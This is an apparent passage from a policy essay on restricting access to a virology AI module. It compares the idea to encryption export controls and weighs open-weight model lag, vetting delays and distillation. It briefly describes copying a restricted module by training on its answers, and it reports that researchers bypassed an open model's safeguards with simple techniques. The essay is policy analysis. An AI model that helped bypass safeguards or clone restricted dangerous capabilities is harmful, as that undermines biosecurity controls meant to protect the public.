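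A count of products gives an obscure program with a few hundred customers the same weight as a widely sold one, so the controls could still have been effective against the many people who used the weak encryption in their American browsers.

The National Research Council took a similar view in its 1996 report. It considered the spread of encryption inevitable in the long run, yet recommended relaxing export controls gradually instead of abolishing them. A control that was bound to fail eventually could still give police and intelligence agencies time to adapt.

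### The formal test

Part 768 of the EAR contains a procedure for deciding when foreign competition has made a control pointless. A company can submit evidence to BIS that an item is available abroad, and the evidence has to establish that:

- the foreign item is comparable in quality;
- the country in question can actually get it;
- it comes from a source outside the United States;
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

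If the item passes, the government is supposed to lift the control. The president can keep it for national security reasons while American officials try to persuade the supplying countries to restrict the item too. They have six months, which the president can extend to 18.

President Clinton's order of November 1996 excluded encryption from this procedure after the move to the Commerce Department. His reason was that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products seemed to exist.

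The procedure would work badly for AI modules too. It covers only national security controls, whereas BIS controls technology for dangerous viruses mainly under its rules on chemical and biological weapons. It also counts only foreign sources, though a model that an American company publishes makes a capability just as easy to get. Quantity would be easy to prove, because one published file can supply the whole world. Most of the argument would be about quality, and 18 months of negotiation would be longer than every recent estimate of the lag between downloadable models and the best closed ones.

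### How far downloadable models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each downloadable model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best downloadable model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

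The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap at that point was 64 days, a better figure for a licensor because it measures how long the closed model's level of ability was unavailable for download. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true technical lead could be longer.

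The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index of general ability. Its page *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's comparison of countries comes closer to measuring foreign availability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

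Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best downloadable model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. This put it six to seven months behind OpenAI's models, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then.

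The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares scores on 17 tests. Downloadable models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer gap is probably closer to the difference a user would notice.

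None of these figures measures virology directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. A virology module would have to be much better than such a model to be worth restricting.

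### Imitating a module

A rival can copy a capability through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. To distill the virology module, the rival would write a large set of virology questions, record the module's answers, and fine-tune a published model until it answered the same way.

The amount of text needed is manageable. The virology module in the GRAM experiments trained on about 40 million tokens. A single copy of a model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce that much in a little over nine days, and a server that handles many requests at once would take much less time. The copy that Huang and colleagues made from a model's answers was weakest on tests of knowledge, presumably because answers pass on only the facts someone asked about. A module limited to one branch of virology has far fewer facts to ask about than a general model, so it is easier to cover with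 questions.

But the rival needs access to the module. Anyone with an account can query a hosted model, while only the approved laboratories can query a module on their own machines. The threat of distillation therefore comes mainly from licensees and anyone they give access to. The developer can forbid distillation in the contract, though companies disagree about how far the law should restrict it. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a statement supporting open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the statement described training on another model's outputs as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying.

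An outsider can reproduce a restricted module's skills without training on its answers if public data, such as published virology papers, is enough. Some skills don't even require much text. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws.

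A rival may be able to reproduce a narrow module sooner than a whole model, because it can concentrate its effort on one subject. Government tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, offer some support. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern within cybersecurity. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap to the frontier at four months on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and at nearly seven months on long simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

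Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, since they show a longer gap for cybersecurity than for general ability. This is probably a matter of timing, because closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 was not yet competing at that level. Leading companies can also concentrate on a narrow skill, just as their rivals can.

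A virology module may also take longer to imitate than a hacking module. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise millions of times without supervision. Checking advice about a virus may take weeks in a laboratory.

### Two months of vetting

Suppose the developer finishes the virology module on 1 January and a comparable one appears for download on 1 July. The module is then scarce for six months. Vetting the vaccine laboratory takes two months, so its scientists start using the module on 1 March and the license covers four of the six scarce months. A one-year license starting that day would keep restricting the laboratory for eight months after outsiders could get comparable help without one.

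In general, if a module stays scarce for s months and vetting takes v months, the license covers (s − v) ÷ s of that period, or none of it if v is at least s.

| Comparable module appears after | Vetting takes two weeks | Vetting takes two months | Vetting takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 88% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 92% | 67% | 33% |
| 10 months | 95% | 80% | 60% |

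The first row is roughly Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap at release, and the last is the longest estimate from the private tests. Slow vetting shortens the approved users' head start, but it does not give outsiders access any sooner, since nobody outside the company has the module while the laboratory waits. The developer can avoid most of this loss by vetting laboratories before it finishes the module and by not repeating the whole process for every new version. An export license would add to the wait.

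### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction regard a gap of a few months as time for defenders to prepare. The best test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because it could build working exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, which gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

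Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already concluded in June that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. He thought publication would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than creating a new kind of danger.

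A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

Finding flaws protects people only once they have installed the repairs. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn repairs that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit cost about $1,000. Some of the 10,000 flaws the defenders found may therefore still be open to attack. The head start still did some good, because users of GLM-5.3 could not exploit any flaw repaired before August.

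The argument for delay is harder to apply to virology because nobody can patch biological defenses overnight. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers within months, but new vaccines and better hospital ventilation take years. A six-month delay would help biological defenders less than it helped software companies. But one successful release of a dangerous virus could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, so even a short delay may be worthwhile if it does little to hinder legitimate scientists.

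### Whether restriction pushes users abroad

Critics of restriction worry that customers will switch to foreign models that come without conditions. Signatories of the July statement warned policymakers that premature restrictions could drive users to Chinese AI, as Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have the same tools as the few companies that Mythos's owner selects.

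The Business Software Alliance, which had paid for Blaze and colleagues' study of key lengths in the 1990s, joined the argument over open-weight models in December 2026. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the alliance's claim that industries of all kinds benefit from these models, partly through lower costs. Many of the alliance's members sell or use open models and would lose money from restrictions, but they could still be right about their customers.

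Some American customers have already switched to downloadable Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs called this a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and building up American open models. Like the critics, the chairs fear dependence on China, but they propose restricting the Chinese models as well as offering alternatives.

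These companies want general models that they can adapt cheaply, and few of them need help with virology. A developer that publishes a strong general model and withholds only one module gives them little reason to leave. Scientists it turns away, or who can't wait two months for an answer, are the most likely to switch. Some of Pozzi's students switched to Geant4 when they could not get MCNP. The developer's vetting, contract and hardware do not constrain a virologist who turns to an unrestricted Chinese model, so refusing a legitimate laboratory can leave less oversight than approving it.

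China may not keep supplying these substitutes, since its own draft export limits cover models with dangerous abilities. But weights that are already public will stay public, so a developer could write its own version of the foreign availability test into the license. Every few months, independent virologists would compare the module with the best downloadable models, and the developer would drop any restrictions that no longer kept anything scarce. The developer would need to keep the test questions private, or rivals could train on them.
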